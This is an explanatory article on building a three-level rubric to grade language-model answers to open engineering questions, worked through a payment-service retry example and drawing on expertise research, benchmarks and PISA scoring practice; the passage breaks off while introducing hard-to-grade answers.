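# Grading language model answers to engineering questions on a three-level scale from junior to senior

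## What a three-level rubric grades, and why one is needed

Three-level grading evaluates the answers that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, gives to engineering questions with no single right answer. A grader assigns level 0 to an inadequate answer, level 1 to what a competent junior engineer would say, and level 2 to what a senior engineer would say. The grader may be a person or a second language model, called a model grader. Both work from a rubric, a written guide that lists what an answer must contain to earn each grade.

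Most of the vocabulary comes from educational measurement, the study of tests and examinations, where essay grading long predates language models. The engineering questions are ones that come up regularly at work, such as why a system is failing, which of two designs suits a job, or whether a colleague's plan is safe.

### A question about retries

The running example and its three answers are invented. At peak, 5% of requests to a payment service time out, meaning the calling software gives up waiting for a reply. A colleague proposes that the caller automatically retry up to three times. Is this a good idea?

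A level 0 answer: "Yes. Timeouts are usually temporary, and three retries will get nearly all of the failed payments through."

An example of a level 1 answer is "Yes, but wait longer before each retry so that you don't overload a busy service. Also send the same payment ID with every attempt, so that a charge that went through before the timeout isn't made twice."

Here is a level 2 answer: "I wouldn't do it in this form. Timeouts at peak suggest that something is saturated, and four attempts per request could make it fail. Do we know what is saturated? It could be the processors, the database connections or the card network's own limit. Until we know, I'd allow one retry, with a growing delay and a payment ID, and stop retrying once retries exceed a small share of traffic. If the timeouts turn out not to depend on load, for example because they come from one bad network link, three retries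 are fine."

The level 0 answer assumes that each attempt has a 5% chance of failing, regardless of whether earlier attempts failed. Its arithmetic is correct under that assumption. All four attempts fail in 0.05⁴ of cases, or about six in a million, and the average request needs only 1.05 attempts, so the extra load is trivial.

The assumption doesn't hold under overload, because each retry adds to the load that caused the failure. Suppose the service can complete a fixed number of payments per second, C, and rejects the rest at random without using any capacity. If 5% of requests fail, requests must be arriving at C/0.95, or about 1.05C. With the three retries, the service still completes only C payments per second, so 5% of requests still fail. But a request now fails only if all four of its attempts fail, so the chance p that a single attempt fails satisfies p⁴ = 0.05, which makes p about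 0.47. Attempts then arrive at C/(1 − p), or about 1.9C. The retries therefore raise traffic by 80% without changing the share of customers who can't pay.

That example is mild, since a real service usually does some work on a request before it times out. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes a worse case, in which a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100. Clients retry the 100 rejected requests a second later, on top of the normal traffic, so 200 fail, then 300. Eventually the server may run out of memory or processor time and crash, which sends its traffic to the neighbouring servers. Google's advice includes limiting the retries per request and giving each server process a retry budget, for example 60 a minute, after which failed requests are not retried. Google also warns against retrying in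 several layers of a system at once, because the attempts multiply. If the software that calls the payment client also makes four attempts, one click by a customer can lead to sixteen attempts.

Both additions in the level 1 answer are standard practice. *Timeouts, retries and backoff with jitter*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends increasing the time between retries (backoff). It also recommends making operations idempotent, so that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once, because a timeout doesn't prove that the charge failed. Brooker (2022), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, argues that backoff helps with short spikes but mostly defers the work under lasting overload. The exception is a system with a few clients that each send one request at a time, where waiting to retry also delays the next request, but shoppers don't send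 requests this way. The level 1 answer would therefore prevent double charges and get the service through a minute of overload, but not an hour.

So whether the colleague's plan is good depends on a fact the question leaves out. AWS's design guidance page *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* likewise says that retries work well when failures are rare or transient but can make things worse when the cause is overload.

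### Why an answer key does not work

The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare it with a key. If the key for the retry question is "approve", the level 0 and level 1 answers are both correct and the level 2 answer is wrong. If the key is "reject", the level 2 answer is correct, but only until someone finds the bad network link. The three answers differ much less in their verdicts than in their reasons and conditions.

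Running tests is the other common method, at least for software. A programmer could write the retry code that each answer implies and run it against a simulated payment service that times out once and then replies. All three versions would pass. The first version would fail against a simulation of a saturated service, but whoever built that simulation would have to decide what was saturated and how badly, which the question leaves open. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, note that tests give a rigorous target for software repairs, but that in other fields of engineering a single pass/fail suite often doesn't capture correctness. The retry question suggests that tests can also fall short in software when the question is whether to make a change rather than how to code it.

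*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both sides of this line. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, with about 1,760 engineering problems at three task levels, which the paper illustrates with drones. A problem at the lowest level takes one formula, such as finding how much energy a drone uses in 30 minutes at 200 watts (360,000 joules). A problem at the middle level takes several steps, such as working out whether a given battery can carry the drone 6 km, with the first half uphill (it can, using about 40 of its 89 watt-hours). *EngiBench* marks answers at these two levels right or wrong against a reference, with a tolerance of 2% for rounding in complex calculations.

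At the highest task level, the problem is to design a drone system for urban deliveries that balances range, payload and cost. With no number to check, two language models use a rubric for the problem to score each answer from 0 to 10 on up to four abilities: picking out the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing competing goals and handling uncertainty. Human annotators then review the scores. This takes a lot of work to set up, so the set is small. Zhou and colleagues started from nearly 1,000 competition problems, kept only those with an official scoring standard, and ended up with 43.

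Closed questions take far less work to mark than open ones, but a model's results on them don't always predict how well it handles open ones. Across the 16 models in the study, those with higher accuracy on closed problems tended to score higher on open ones too. But Llama 4, a large model from Meta, did fairly well on closed problems and averaged only 3.8 out of 10 on open ones, below the 4.3 of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. On one problem, Llama 4 scored zero for weighing competing goals because its answer had no trade-off analysis, while GPT-4.1 scored 7.5. Newer models have long since overtaken all of these, but the mismatch is still a reason to grade open answers directly.

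### The vocabulary of grading

The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines a scoring rubric as the "established criteria, including rules, principles, and illustrations" for scoring constructed responses, which are answers the test taker produces instead of picking from a list. A criterion is one thing the rubric requires the grader to judge, such as whether an answer prevents double charges. In a three-level rubric, the lower boundary separates levels 0 and 1, and the upper boundary separates levels 1 and 2.

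Descriptions of levels tend to be abstract, so rubric writers often attach examples. McTighe and Arter (2000), in *Glossary of Assessment Terms*, call these anchors: pieces of work that illustrate each point on a scoring scale. The three retry answers above can serve as anchor answers. (The anchor items in the NCME glossary are something else, namely questions that appear in several versions of a test so that testers can put the scores on a common scale.)

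In holistic scoring, the grader weighs the criteria together and gives the whole answer one grade. In analytic scoring, the grader scores each aspect separately and then combines the scores. A checklist rubric is a more detailed version of this, with many yes/no criteria whose points are added up. The choice of method can change the result. Suppose an answer to the retry question includes the growing delay, the payment ID, the cap on retries and a sensible alarm, but never suggests that the service might be saturated. On a checklist of these five items it gets four points, but a holistic grader might leave it at level 1, judging that its author missed the problem.

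The three levels form an ordinal scale. Level 2 is better than level 1, and level 1 is better than level 0, but the two steps are not necessarily equal. An average of 1.3 over a hundred answers therefore depends on an assumption about how much each step is worth.

Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings of the same answers give the same scores. Researchers measure it with statistics such as kappa and the intraclass correlation. How much reliability a rubric needs depends on the stakes. In the testing standards it publishes with two other bodies, the American Psychological Association (APA) asks for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse and accepts less when other information will confirm or correct the score.

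Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. It applies to an interpretation of the score for a particular use, so the APA standards call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. For example, a run of level 2 grades on questions like the retry one might be good evidence that a model's advice on web services is worth reading, but poor evidence that the model could run the payments team. The standards also name two ways an interpretation can fail. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, as twenty questions about web services would if the claim were about engineering in general. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something the test isn't meant to measure, such as the length of an answer, affects the scores. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because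 graders who all reward length will agree with each other very well.

### Three meanings of "level"

People use the word "level" for the difficulty of a question, the quality of an answer and the seniority of a person. These meanings are easy to confuse, especially when the labels sound alike.

The ERI benchmark has levels of the first kind. Naser and colleagues divided engineering into nine fields and 55 subdomains, crossed these with seven types of task and three difficulty tiers (undergraduate, graduate and professional), and had a language model write 50 questions with reference answers for every combination, 57,750 in all. In troubleshooting, an undergraduate question goes from a symptom to a likely cause. A graduate question calls for several hypotheses and tests to tell them apart, and a professional one calls for triage in the field that attends to safety, containment and documentation.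 The tier was part of the instruction for writing each question, so it was fixed before any model answered. It therefore describes the question rather than a model's answer, although the tier descriptions read a lot like descriptions of junior and senior answers, and someone writing a rubric might be tempted to copy them.

ERI measures the quality of an answer separately from the tier of the question, so a model can earn a 5 on an undergraduate question or a 1 on a professional one. Three language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference answer, and Naser and colleagues averaged the scores. Scores were highest on undergraduate questions, lower on professional ones and lowest on graduate ones, so the tiers did not follow the order of difficulty that their names suggest. GPT-5, the best model, scored 0.06 points lower on graduate questions than on undergraduate ones, while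 small models scored about 0.3 points lower. A language model wrote the questions and human experts had not checked the reference answers, so "professional" is best read as the level that the question writer was aiming for.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of how far apart the two kinds of level can be. One of their problems, at the highest task level, concerns weather stations that have to exchange data within eight minutes with at least a 97% chance of success, although the secondary stations' transmissions get through only 80% of the time. One model's answer included the 80% figure and used it to work out the average number of reports received, but never considered sending anything twice. It scored 1.25 out of 10. (Retries were the missing idea in that problem, while in the payment question they are the trap, which is one more reason not to award points for the word.)

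The third meaning concerns people. In the NCME glossary, a performance level classifies a test taker's competency, with labels that may run from "novice" to "expert". Seniority at work reflects years of projects and how a company promotes people. A three-level rubric covers much less than either, because it grades a single answer. A senior engineer with a meeting in two minutes may well approve the three retries, while a new graduate who spent last month cleaning up after an overloaded service may ask at once what is saturated. The senior engineer's answer is still level 0, and the graduate's is on its way to level 2. The names "junior" and "senior" are a prediction about which engineers usually give which answers, and researchers can test it by grading the answers of engineers whose experience they already know.

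## What separates junior from senior engineering reasoning

Level 2 needs a definition before anyone can test whether senior engineers earn it more often than junior ones. Decades of studies comparing experts with beginners suggest what the upper boundary should capture. Most of these studies used students as the beginners, however. A junior engineer already has a degree and a job, so the gap that a three-level rubric has to detect is probably narrower.

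### Recognising the kind of problem

The best-known comparison comes from physics. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems that shared objects or terms, such as blocks on an inclined plane. The PhD students mostly grouped problems that could be solved with the same physical law, such as conservation of energy, even if the problems looked nothing alike. The PhD students also took longer (45 seconds per problem, compared with 30), possibly because finding the law takes more analysis than spotting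 an inclined plane.

In another part of the study, two experts and two beginners had three minutes to say everything they could about a type of problem. On inclined planes, one beginner described the angle of the slope, the mass and height of the block, the friction and a possible pulley, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, said when each applies, and then covered much the same details. The two would have scored similarly on a checklist of relevant facts. The expert's advantage was connecting the facts to a method and knowing when that method applies.

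Experts seem to differ from beginners more in what they infer from a problem's wording than in which words they notice. When Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight beginners to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the two groups chose largely the same ones, though the experts chose fewer. When asked what had led them to an approach, two experienced physics teachers often named features that the text didn't state, such as "no external forces", while two beginners named things like friction and gravity.

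The retry question has a similar structure. It most visibly mentions timeouts and retries, so an engineer who has read about retries will think of payment IDs and growing delays between attempts. The question also includes the words "at peak". An engineer who gives the level 2 answer infers from them that the service is saturated, and so treats overload as the problem to solve rather than how to retry.

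These physics results come from small groups, and later work complicates them. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, confirmed that experts rely mainly on principles, but found that surface similarity clearly hurt the experts' judgments too. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a sorting task to three whole classes and got results that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. Eight undergraduates are therefore a weak guide to how most beginners sort problems. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh describe sorting by principle as one of several proxy predictors of expertise, which seems about right.

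### Finding out what the problem is

In *Engineering design processes*, Atman, Adams and colleagues (2007) used a task closer to real engineering work than sorting cards. They asked 19 practising engineers from various industries, 26 first-year engineering students and 24 fourth-year engineering students to design a playground while thinking aloud. The task took two to three hours, according to the abstract of a talk on this research at the University of Kent. The practising engineers spent more time than the students on the task overall and on every stage of it, including working out what the problem was. They also gathered more information, and more kinds of it.

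This is the most direct evidence for rewarding an answer that asks questions. However, a grader can't see time spent, and a long list of questions takes little effort to write. For the retry question, "What programming language is the client written in?" asks for missing information, but the reply would hardly affect the decision. "Do we know what is saturated?" is worth more because the right number of retries depends on it.

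Wieman and Price, who study science and engineering education at Stanford University, published a more detailed account of expert reasoning with their colleagues in 2021. They interviewed more than 50 experts in science, medicine and engineering about how each had solved a particular problem at work, and recorded every decision the expert had to make. The decisions fell into 29 types, such as which features matter, what information is needed, which simplifications are acceptable, which solution is best and how well the chosen approach is working. The average interview contained 85% of those types. To make these decisions, the experts predicted what would happen using simplified mental models of how things in their field affect one another.

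The interviews had no junior comparison group, so they can't show that juniors skip these decisions. Wieman and Price argue that nearly all 29 decisions apply at every level of education, though the knowledge needed to make them well changes. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* describes a tutoring program, based on this research, that takes beginners in chemistry through decisions about assumptions and missing information. If first-year students can learn to state an assumption, a rubric shouldn't treat every stated assumption as a sign of seniority.

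Wieman and Price also warn that question writers can make the important decisions for the person answering. Their example is a school science test about the dangers of running in hot weather that specifies which variables to investigate and even how many measurements to take. The retry question would have the same problem if it began "The database is saturated at peak". Instead, it presents a colleague's flawed plan, a format Wieman and Price recommend because it narrows the range of possible answers but still leaves the reader to find the flaw.

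### What experienced software engineers value

There is more testimony about software expertise than observation of it. Li, Ko and Zhu (2015), in *What Makes A Great Software Engineer?*, asked 59 experienced Microsoft engineers to describe what made a great engineer they had worked with great. The interviews produced 53 attributes. Many, such as passion and perseverance, can't be seen in a single answer. Others could be, such as weighing trade-offs, anticipating problems, and checking that a change in one place won't break something in another. The list also includes knowing when to stop analysing and act. This is a useful check on rewarding answers for asking questions, because an answer that asks six questions about the payment service and recommends nothing leaves the colleague no closer to a decision.

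*What distinguishes great software engineers?* (Li, Ko and Begel, 2019) reports a follow-up survey in which 1,926 Microsoft engineers rated how essential each attribute was. It concludes that great engineers stand out by writing good code, taking future value and costs into account, making informed decisions, not making other people's jobs harder, and continuing to learn. One very senior engineer described looking for a decision that is "viable, whether A or B happens", so nobody has to settle the argument between A and B first.

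Retrying with a limit, as in the level 2 answer to the retry question, is a decision of this kind. Suppose the limit is 10% of normal traffic. If the timeouts are random, a single retry cuts failures from 5% to 0.25%. If the service is saturated, retries add at most 10% to the traffic, whereas the colleague's plan would add 80%. The team can therefore start limited retries today, before it finds the cause of the timeouts.

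For *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018), Baltes and Diehl surveyed 335 developers who were not all from one company. When asked which skills an expert should have, the 213 developers in the later rounds mentioned problem-solving 84 times, communication 42 times and assessing trade-offs 19 times. Like the Microsoft studies, this survey collected opinions about experts and did not compare how stronger and weaker engineers answered the same question.

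### Six markers in an answer

Together, these studies suggest six things that a grader could look for in a written answer. Some are already common in teaching. Engineered Judgment's *Reasoning Rubric (v2)*, written for university engineering courses, scores criteria such as problem framing, assumptions and trade-offs from 0 to 4. To earn a 4 for trade-offs, a student must compare alternatives and say what would change the choice. To earn a 4 for defending a decision, a student must give evidence, state the uncertainty and say what would change the conclusion. These requirements are sensible, but the rubric comes with no data on whether students who meet them are better engineers, so it is evidence only of what is conventional in teaching.

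| Marker | Example for the retry question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | "Timeouts at peak suggest that something is saturated" | Expert–student differences in Chi and colleagues and Atman and colleagues |
| Asking for missing information | "Do we know what is saturated?" | Expert–student differences in Atman and colleagues |
| Stating assumptions and conditions | "If the timeouts turn out not to depend on load, three retries are fine" | Partial: a few experts in Chi and colleagues gave conditions for their methods; the interviews that Wieman and Price describe had no juniors |
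| Foreseeing effects on other parts of the system | "Four attempts per request could make it fail" | Opinions of experienced engineers in Li and colleagues |
| Weighing alternatives | One limited retry compared with three | Opinions in Li and colleagues and Baltes and Diehl |
| Saying how to check the decision | "Plot last week's timeout rate against traffic" | Mostly convention, as in Engineered Judgment |

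There is some indirect evidence for the last marker, planning how to check a decision after it takes effect. *Engineering student design processes looking at evaluation practices across problems*, an American conference paper, reports that first-year students who spent more time evaluating their designs tended to produce better ones. But evaluating a design before handing it in is different from planning a later check, and stronger students may simply do more of both. The level 2 anchor answer has no such plan, so if the rubric required all six markers, its own example of a senior answer would fail.

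The level 1 answer also has a marker, since it includes the risks of overload and double charges. It stays at level 1 because it presents overload as a possible side effect of retrying, when overload is the most likely cause of the timeouts.

An answer could also have nearly all the markers and still miss the point:

"I'm assuming these are random network faults. Three retries would recover more payments than two, but customers would wait longer. How long will they wait before giving up? I'd start with two and check the success rate after a week."

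This answer states an assumption, weighs alternatives, asks for information and plans a check. But the assumption is probably wrong, and two retries would still add a lot of traffic at peak. The answer deserves level 1 at most, although stating the assumption lets a colleague object to it. The other markers count for little here because the framing is wrong. For this question, the upper boundary should therefore depend mainly on whether the answer recognises possible saturation and changes the plan accordingly. The remaining markers can help a grader decide how well the answer follows through.

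### Two stage theories that rubric writers borrow

Some rubric writers start from a general theory of how people acquire skills. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, developed one around 1980, drawing on pilots, chess players, drivers and language learners. In the Dreyfus model, a novice follows rules regardless of the situation, and an advanced beginner starts to recognise recurring situations. A competent performer chooses a goal and plans around it. A proficient performer immediately sees what matters but has to work out what to do, while an expert usually sees what to do immediately too.

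Level 1 shouldn't be equated with the competent stage of the Dreyfus model, or level 2 with the expert stage, because the model describes people, and a person's stage varies with the task. Baltes and Diehl point out that an excellent programmer in one language isn't automatically excellent in another. They also chose not to use stages in their own theory because they see improvement as gradual and full of corrections.

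Even experienced developers can rate their own skill differently when the stages are described differently. Baltes and Diehl asked developers to rate their Java programming skill on a plain scale from novice to expert, and later on a scale with descriptions based on the Dreyfus stages. A group of mostly older, very experienced developers rated themselves somewhat higher the second time, while a group of active Java developers showed no significant change. The study had no independent measure of skill, so there was no way to tell which ratings were more accurate.

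The model's account of expert intuition also doesn't fit well with some of the studies above. The PhD students in physics sorted more slowly than the undergraduates, and the practising engineers spent longer working out what the playground problem was. The Dreyfus brothers accept that experts deliberate when the stakes are high and there is time, which fits the playground task better. If so, a grader can't identify an expert by either quick certainty or careful deliberation.

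SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) suits grading better because it classifies answers. The education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis published it in 1982. A prestructural answer misses the point, a unistructural one uses a single relevant idea, and a multistructural one gives several ideas without connecting them. A relational answer connects the ideas into an explanation, and an extended abstract answer applies that explanation to new cases.

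On the retry question, the level 0 answer is unistructural because its one idea is that timeouts are usually temporary. The level 1 answer is roughly multistructural because it addresses one risk with a delay and another with a payment ID. The level 2 answer is relational because it uses the suspected cause of the timeouts to decide the number of retries, the limit on them and what the team should find out. SOLO also explains why the earlier answer with four of the five checklist points could stay at level 1, since those points don't together explain what is going on.

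In SOLO, the line between listing several ideas and connecting them can be blurry. The level 1 answer does connect waiting longer with not overloading the service, so graders might disagree about whether it is relational. A more serious weakness is that an answer can be well connected and wrong. For example, an answer might say, "The database runs out of connections at peak, so requests time out while they queue. If we raise the timeout to 30 seconds, they'll get their turn and we won't need retries." Every part supports the next. But if requests arrive about 5% faster than the service can complete them, the queue keeps growing, and after roughly ten minutes even a 30-second timeout is too short. A rubric can use SOLO to describe how the parts of an answer should fit together, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge which explanations are sound.

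### When experts leave the reasoning out

All of these markers depend on the answer including its reasoning, which experts often leave out. To get around this, Chi and colleagues asked participants to explain their piles, and Atman and colleagues had theirs think aloud. Even in the interviews that Wieman and Price describe, some decisions showed only as a choice of one action over another, and only people with a high level of expertise in the same field could recognise them.

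A grader usually has only the text. A senior engineer might answer the retry question with "No. One retry at most, and find out what's saturated." This is much shorter than the level 1 answer and gives no reasons, so a grader who counts explanations might put it at level 1 or even level 0. A grader who has dealt with an overloaded service might fill in the missing argument and give it level 2, partly crediting the engineer with the grader's own knowledge. Here the word "saturated" does show the engineer's framing. "No, that will make it worse" shows much less, because it could come from someone who has thought through the overload or from someone who once heard that retries are bad.

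One argument for marking short replies down is that explaining things is part of a senior engineer's work. The engineers whom Li, Ko and Zhu interviewed saw tailoring a message to the listener as the most important part of communicating well. A colleague who proposes three retries probably doesn't know why they are dangerous, so a bare "no" helps little. But a short reply might be ideal for another senior engineer in the middle of an outage. If the grade is meant to describe engineering judgment alone, marking down brevity adds the construct-irrelevant variance that the testing standards warn about. The rubric writer has to decide whether to grade communication as well, and the question should specify who the answer is for.

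The simplest remedy is to ask for the reasoning without hinting at what it should contain. A question can include "Explain your answer to a colleague who hasn't worked on this service", but "Consider whether the service might be saturated" would reveal most of what separates level 2 from level 1. Wieman and Price note that people at an intermediate level may overlook a factor when the question is broad but recognise its importance once someone mentions it. Their tests therefore start broad and become more specific, and test takers can't go back to change earlier answers. Scorers consider both the quality of the reasoning and whether the person made a decision before being prompted for it.

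A grader could do the same with the retry question by following it with "What would change your mind?" and then "What happens if the service is already at its limit?" If the terse engineer answers the open follow-up with "If the timeouts don't rise with traffic, I'd allow three", they have supplied the missing reasoning and level 2 is justified. A good answer to the last question is weaker evidence, because a junior engineer who hadn't thought of overload can often work out its effects once someone else mentions it.

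## Writing the three levels

A grader still needs rules for telling an answer that recognises possible saturation from one that only mentions it. School testing has a well-established procedure for writing such rules. The rubric writer states the one ability a question tests, collects answers, sorts them into levels and looks for what separates neighbouring levels. The writer then describes each difference as something a grader can find in an answer, attaches anchor answers, and tests and revises the rubric.

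### One ability per question

The theory behind this procedure comes from the BEAR Assessment System, named after the Berkeley Evaluation and Assessment Research Center. Wilson, in *Construct Modeling*, calls the ability to be measured the construct and describes it with a construct map, a line from less of the ability to more, with qualitatively different levels marked along it. The tester designs questions to bring out the ability, then defines the outcome space, the set of categories into which graders sort the answers, with a score for each. A measurement model translates the scores back into places on the map. (Wilson (2023), in *Constructing Measures*, calls this last part the Wright map, after a chart that shows people and questions on the same scale.) If the results don't fit the map, the tester revises it and repeats the process.

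Wilson assumes that the ability causes the answer, and the grader infers the ability from the answer. Wilson warns that test developers who have only a vague sense that their questions relate to the ability end up choosing questions arbitrarily and can't use the results to improve either the questions or their idea of the ability.

The retry question tests the ability to judge whether a proposed fix suits the likely cause of a failure. A junior engineer accepts the fix without question. A mid-level engineer makes the fix safer to carry out, and a senior engineer decides whether to use it at all based on the likely cause.

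This map doesn't mention payments, so it also works for other questions. Suppose a colleague proposes a cache, a store of recent results, to speed up a slow shopping website. Someone answering at level 1 might make stored prices expire so that customers don't see old ones. Someone answering at level 2 would ask whether the slow pages ever get the same request twice, because a cache can't help if they don't. Wilson and Carstensen (2007), in *Assessment to Improve Learning in Mathematics*, build each map around a single characteristic, so a rubric writer who follows them would need a second map and a second grade for how clearly an engineer explains things.

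One of Wilson's examples is a map for high school chemistry. Students at the lowest of its five levels describe what they can observe, those at the next use chemical terms and symbols, and those in the middle relate ideas to one another. One question is why butyric acid smells putrid and ethyl acetate smells sweet, although they have the same molecular formula. A student correctly answered that the atoms are arranged differently, which earned the second level. According to the comment for teachers, the answer "stops short of examining structure-property relationships". Examining them would have put it at the middle level. Similarly, the level 1 retry answer gives sound advice about retrying but doesn't consider what is causing the timeouts.

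### Full, partial and no credit

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has long used a three-level format in which graders give an answer full, partial or no credit. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (Šindelář, Prášil and colleagues, 2026) uses PISA answers with these grades coded as 2, 1 and 0.

The OECD's released scoring guides start with the "question intent", which for a reading question about Lake Chad includes "integrating information in text and graph". That guide then describes the answers that earn credit and gives none to "other responses", so the writer doesn't have to predict every bad answer. Blank answers get a separate code, which would also be useful for grading language models, because a blank answer caused by a crash isn't evidence of poor judgment.

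Full credit depends on what an answer refers to. In a question from the OECD's *Take the Test* (2009), students have to explain why earthquakes probably didn't cause a fever that was killing women in two hospital wards. Answers get full credit if they refer to the difference in death rates between the wards. One of the four student answers that the scoring guide gives as examples only notes that the second ward's rate "isn't as high" and suggests that the first ward had something to do with it. This answer is short and doesn't mention earthquakes, but it gets full credit because it refers to the difference.

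Such a rule can still be hard to meet. To get the top score on a question about acid rain, students had to recognise explicitly why an experiment included a control. The OECD's *PISA 2006 Technical Report* (2009) puts that score at 717 on the PISA scale, where the average was about 500.

Graders of PISA's 2022 creative thinking test could give partial credit only in some cases, so not every question had a middle level, according to the OECD's *Scoring methods and coding design in the PISA CT rescoring project*. If an engineering question has no natural middle-level (level 1) answer, it is probably better to replace the question than to invent such an answer.

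### Sorting answers before writing rules

Early advice to TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science education, was to base scoring codes on real evidence and tie them to specific answers or strategies rather than generic types. For the retry question, that means collecting perhaps a few dozen answers from engineers of varying experience and from several language models, including weak ones. Two engineers can then separately sort the answers into three piles, marking the words they based each decision on.

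It helps to record what an answer contains before grading it. EQAP's *How data were analysed* describes this practice in a school assessment for the Pacific Islands. When students had to add a bar to a graph, coders used different codes for a bar, a mark and a straight line at the right position. Decisions about credit came afterwards. Codes for the retry question might include "adds a delay", "gives overload as a side effect", "gives overload as the cause" and "limits the retries". If two engineers disagree about a grade, the codes show whether they read the answer differently or valued the same content differently.

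The most informative comparison is between the strongest answer in one pile and the weakest in the pile above. At the upper boundary, these might be:

"Yes, but back off between attempts, since the service is probably overloaded at peak."

"Is it overloaded at peak? If so, retries will make it worse, so let's hold off until we've checked."

Both answers connect the timeouts to overload, but only the one that holds off lets this change whether the caller retries. The other keeps all three retries and only spreads them out. At the lower boundary, the pair might be:

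"Yes, but follow best practice and monitor it closely."

"Fine, but use the same payment ID each time so nobody pays twice."

Only the answer with the payment ID identifies a danger and gives the colleague a way to avoid it.

The engineers should sort without knowing who wrote each answer. If they put an answer in the top pile because a senior engineer wrote it, the rubric will reflect job titles, and a later check that senior engineers score higher will be partly circular. To avoid the same circularity, that check should use answers that weren't in the sort.

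### Working from the likely mistake

A rubric writer can also predict the mistakes that answers will contain and write criteria that catch them. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses this approach for 223 workplace tasks, such as judging a takeover offer or a lawyer's advice. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises, without a hint, what kind of problem it faces. The notes for each task record the common errors and the insight that separates a correct analysis from a plausible wrong one. At least three language models independently drafted criteria from these notes, and Maloo selected and combined the strongest.

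Maloo tests whether a rubric is too easy by asking whether an answer with the predicted error would pass. On the retry question, the predicted error is to treat overload only as a side effect of retrying, as the level 1 anchor answer does. Suppose a draft rubric gives level 2 to any answer that "identifies the risk of overload". The level 1 anchor answer would pass, because it recommends longer waits "so that you don't overload a busy service". The draft is therefore too easy, and has to require an answer to give load as a possible cause and limit the retries for that reason.

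A rubric can also be too strict. Maloo imagines answers of different quality and adjusts the criteria if a competent, insightful one fails a mandatory criterion. For the retry question, such an answer might be "The service is full at peak, so put failed payments in a queue and send them when traffic drops." This answer deals with the overload, but it would fail if level 2 required a cap on immediate retries. Level 2 should therefore also accept postponing the retries.

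KWBench has five mandatory criteria per task, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. An answer that meets all five gets 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for five "good-to-have" criteria and up to 0.25 for five "ideal" ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models that Maloo tested, met all five mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. On the 158 tasks where it failed, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so a plain checklist would have given substantial credit to polished work on the wrong problem.

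A three-level rubric can't copy this gate directly, because KWBench gives zero to any answer that lacks the key insight. The level 1 retry answer lacks it, so it would score the same as the level 0 answer. In a three-level rubric, the insight should separate level 2 from level 1, and the gate should cover only errors that make an answer unsafe to follow.

KWBench's gates also may not separate experts from everyone else very well. One task is to draft goals for a performance improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer. All 16 models scored zero on it. Some of the mandatory criteria apply to the goals themselves, such as a rule that none may depend on colleagues' cooperation, but another requires the response to acknowledge the risk of a lawsuit. A manager who drafted excellent goals but deliberately left out that risk, because the document could end up in court,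 would also score zero. Maloo had practitioners review the tasks' annotations but acknowledges having no human baseline. Anyone who writes a gate should check that good engineers pass it.

### The rubric for the retry question

The rubric below tests one ability: deciding whether a proposed fix suits the likely cause of a failure.

| Grade | Give this grade if | Anchor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The answer gives load as a likely or possible cause of the timeouts (for example "saturated", "overloaded" or "out of connections") and for that reason rejects, postpones or limits the retries | Typical: "I wouldn't do it in this form. Timeouts at peak suggest that something is saturated…" Borderline: "Is it overloaded at peak? If so, retries will make it worse, so let's hold off until we've checked." |
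| Level 1 | The answer doesn't reach level 2, but it identifies something that can go wrong when the caller retries a payment and gives a step that reduces the danger | Typical: "Yes, but wait longer before each retry…" Borderline with level 0: "Fine, but use the same payment ID each time so nobody pays twice." Borderline with level 2: "Yes, but back off between attempts, since the service is probably overloaded at peak." |
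| Level 0 | Any other answer, including a yes or no without a reason | Typical: "Yes. Timeouts are usually temporary…" Borderline: "Yes, but follow best practice and monitor it closely." |

An answer gets level 0, whatever else it contains, if it adds a step that could charge customers twice or tells the colleague to keep retrying without limit.

Notes for graders:

- Count an idea only if it changes what the colleague should do.
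- One word, such as "saturated", can be enough to give load as the cause. The answer doesn't have to explain why retries add load.
- A longer delay between retries is not enough for level 2.
- An answer that leaves out payment IDs can still get any level and doesn't fail the gate.
- Ignore length, formatting and confidence.

The borderline anchors matter more than the typical ones because graders rarely need help with an answer from the middle of a level. Wilson and Carstensen write that the BEAR system gives teachers examples of student work at every score level for every task. Wilson's examples also come with agreed scores and explanations. For the borderline answer that backs off because of overload, the explanation could be "Gives load as the cause but still allows all three retries."

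### Three answers that are hard to grade

Most of the notes, and the gate, are there because of particular answers. One is the long answer that includes every senior idea and applies none:

"Retries are a proven reliability pattern, but they have important trade-offs. Key concepts include exponential backoff, idempotency, retry budgets, saturation and cascading failures. Observability is also essential, so dashboards should cover latency and error rates. It helps to weigh customer experience against system load and agree on an acceptable failure rate with stakeholders. Given these factors, retrying up to three times is sensible."

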